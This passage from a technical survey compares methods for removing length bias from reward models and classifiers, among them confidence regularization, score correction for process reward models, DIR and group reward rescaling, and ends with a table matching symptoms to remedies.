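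target for label j = p_j^(1−β) / Σ_k p_k^(1−β)

Finally, a new model with the same architecture learns to reproduce these targets. If β is near 0, the target is close to the teacher's prediction, and if β is near 1, the target is almost uniform. With two answers, the formula multiplies the teacher's log-odds by 1 − β. For example, if the teacher gives the chosen answer 90% and the length expert gives it 66% because it is longer, the target is 68%. If the length expert gives it 34% instead, the target is 81%.

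On MNLI, the method kept ordinary BERT's accuracy of 84.3%, and it raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%. The product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost accuracy on MNLI. On FEVER, where a classifier checks claims against evidence, the method raised accuracy from 85.8% to 86.4%, while the product of experts lowered it to 83.3%. Learning from a teacher without any softening raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, so part of the benefit comes from the teacher alone. The method requires a second full training run and has no strength setting to tune.

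However, it removes less of a strong bias. On the non-duplicates in PAWS, accuracy rose by 10 points, a quarter of the gain from the product of experts. On QQP, so many examples had a β near 1 that most targets were almost uniform, which probably caused the drop in accuracy there.

None of these experiments involved a reward model, and judging by the arithmetic, the correction would probably be mild. Since 1 − β is never negative, the target never reverses the teacher's preference on a training pair. In the invented example, one pair has equally good answers, one of them 2 SD longer. The teacher's gap of 0.6 on that pair is pure bias, and softening reduces it to an average of 0.24. On a pair of equal length, a gap of 0.6 that is pure quality shrinks to 0.30, so the bias falls by only a fifth relative to quality. The method can therefore remedy lost ability where some remaining bias is tolerable,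 but it halves the gaps between equally long answers, so the scale needs refitting afterward.

### A constant in place of the length

Another idea is to keep the bias expert during reinforcement learning but feed it the same input for every answer, say a length of 200 tokens. This resembles a step in the causal analysis of Zheng and colleagues, who consider what a reward model would predict if length were held at a reference value. When the reward is a sum, the constant does nothing:

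[m(A) + b(200)] − [m(B) + b(200)] = m(A) − m(B)

Using a constant for the bias expert gives the same rankings and Bradley-Terry probabilities as dropping the expert. This is still true if the constant varies by prompt, such as the prompt's typical answer length. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a shift that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty. Such a shift could matter only if rewards are clipped at a threshold.

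If the reward multiplies the two scores, a constant length input changes the scale of the rewards but not their ranking. The constant can affect the ranking only when a single network combines the text and the length in a more complicated way, so that the effect of the text depends on the length it is given. Even then, the network can get the real length from the text.

### Correcting the score of a finished model

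Zheng and colleagues leave the bias in during training and subtract an estimate of it when they score a step of a mathematical solution. Let r be the reward model's score, between 0 and 1, b the bias estimator's output and ℓ the number of tokens in the step. The corrected score is

r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · ℓ = σ(b) · (r − c) − α · ℓ

In the second form, r − c is always negative at c = 1.1, a setting that worked well across models. A higher bias estimate therefore lowers the score, but by much less for good steps. When σ(b) rises from 0.3 to 0.4, a step with r = 0.95 loses 0.015 and one with r = 0.3 loses 0.08, whereas a fixed penalty for length would lower both scores by the same amount.

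A separately trained estimator and the length penalty each raised average accuracy on the Llama solutions by only 0.3 points when used alone, but together they raised it by 2.2 points. The penalty has to stay small, since raising α from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the jointly trained version cut accuracy by 4.7 points. On MATH500 problems solved by a stronger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the correction raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.4%.

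The estimator is practical because it can be added to a reward model that someone else has trained, in about three hours on one consumer graphics card. Three published process reward models gained an average of 0.5, 2.2 and 0.9 points on the Llama solutions, but one of them lost 0.9 points on solutions from another model.

This formula doesn't carry over directly to preference reward models, because their scores have no fixed range. Developers can still subtract the length score from an ordinary reward model, but subtracting all of it gives q − 0.5l again. Subtracting 0.375 of it gives q, the same reward as adding 0.625 of the length score to the main expert. The choice between subtracting and adding depends on which model the developer already has.

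A finished model can also be corrected by removing the padding direction from its activations, as Fein and colleagues did. This corrects the error whether the model scores padding too high or too low, and it did not reduce accuracy in their tests. It needs only the finished model and some padded answers, so it should also work on an over-corrected main expert.

### Removing information about length

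Li and colleagues' method, debiasing via information optimization for reward models (DIR), uses no bias expert. It takes the difference between the reward model's last-layer activations for the two answers in a pair, and a small classifier is trained to predict from this difference which answer is longer. The reward model minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times an estimate of how much information the activations contain about length. Training alternates between the two networks and took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for an ordinary reward model.

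DIR was compared with the earlier methods by running PPO on two Llama 3 policies, a finished chat model (Instruct) and a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The length penalty subtracts 0.001 per token from the reward. The first two columns of results are averages over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and the last two are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

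| Reward in PPO | Benchmarks, Instruct (%) | Benchmarks, SFT (%) | Win rate, Instruct (%) | Win rate, SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 63.31 | 56.94 | 13.21 | 3.93 |
| Product of experts | 63.14 | 57.85 | 11.41 | 3.28 |
| Length penalty | 61.36 | 56.54 | not given | not given |
| ALBM | 63.92 | 57.72 | 10.61 | 5.08 |
| DIR | 66.20 | 59.25 | 19.66 | 5.46 |

DIR leads in every column. With the Instruct policy, its answers on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, were also shorter than ALBM's, at 679 tokens against 722. The product of experts and ALBM are hard to tell apart from the ordinary reward model, and the length penalty does worse than all of them.

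It is doubtful how much of DIR's lead comes from reducing length bias. The correlation between its reward scores and length was 0.468, compared with 0.533 for an ordinary reward model, so most of the correlation remained. For the Instruct policy, three of the nine benchmarks (instruction following, reading comprehension and trivia) account for almost 90% of the lead over the ordinary reward model. Scores on these three varied widely between methods. On reading comprehension, for example, DIR scored 62.0%, while the length penalty, the worst method overall, scored 78.9%.

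At full strength, DIR would over-correct as ODIN does. In the invented example, the only score of the form q + k·l that carries no information about length is q − 0.5l. Setting λ = 1 leaves some of the influence of length in place, which may be why it worked. When Li and colleagues raised λ to 10, accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench rose from 47.9% to 64.4%, but accuracy on Easy fell from 88.9% to 74.9% and on Normal by 2.3 points. Accuracy on RewardBench fell so far that they call the result "over-correction". DIR also can't capture the shape of a curved length bias, because its classifier predicts only which answer is longer and not by how much, although Li and colleagues argue that mutual information handles curved biases.

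DIR is more useful against leakage, because each additional bias needs only another small classifier. In a test on data with artificial flattery, correcting for length alone raised overall RM-Bench accuracy from 67.3% to 68.4%, and correcting for length and flattery together raised it to 70.0%. When the wrong answer flattered the user, however, the joint version was less accurate than a version that corrected for flattery alone (84.4% against 88.6%), though still more accurate than an ordinary reward model (82.6%).

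### From symptom to first remedy

If answers keep growing even though the reward model passes its tests, the repair should be made in reinforcement learning. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales rewards relative to the other answers in the group. With standard GRPO, the answers of a Qwen3-8B policy on Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, they averaged 1,178 tokens, and the policy's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

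The table gives the remedy to try first for each symptom. "Tested" means someone has tried the remedy on that fault, and "inferred" means the pairing is based on the arithmetic above or on results from a different kind of model. After any repair, the developer should repeat the same tests on the reward model, including some on answers from a trained policy. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out over-correction or a shift to another bias.

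| Symptom | First remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Padding lowers the score by about the same amount on all prompts | Return a fixed share of a length-only expert's score, set by padding tests | Inferred |
| The size of that penalty differs between kinds of prompt | A weight set by the prompt, as in ALBM, with a cap on the length term | Weight tested by Bu and colleagues, with mixed re-tests; cap inferred |
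| The model over-corrects where the prompt shows that length is a poor guide | Learned-mixin, with the weight recorded during training | Tested on classifiers by Clark and colleagues; inferred for reward models |
| The model over-corrects and retraining is impossible | Remove the padding direction | Tested by Fein and colleagues on models without a bias expert; inferred for a main expert |
| Accuracy falls on length-matched pairs and the bias expert reads the text | Retrain with an expert that sees only length | Inferred |
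| The bias expert is overconfident | Calibrate it, freeze it and retrain | Tested on classifiers; inferred for reward models |
| Accuracy falls because length predicts most of the training choices | Confidence regularization | Tested on classifiers by Utama and colleagues; inferred for reward models |
| Rankings are good but the scale is wrong | Fit one temperature on length-matched pairs | Inferred |
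| The reward leaks through another feature that can be labeled | Add a DIR term for that feature | Tested by Li and colleagues for length with flattery; inferred for a main expert |
| A finished process reward model favors long steps | Subtract a bias estimate when scoring | Tested by Zheng and colleagues, mainly on mathematics |
| Answers keep growing although the reward model passes | Rescale rewards within each group | Tested with GRPO in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*; inferred for a main expert |
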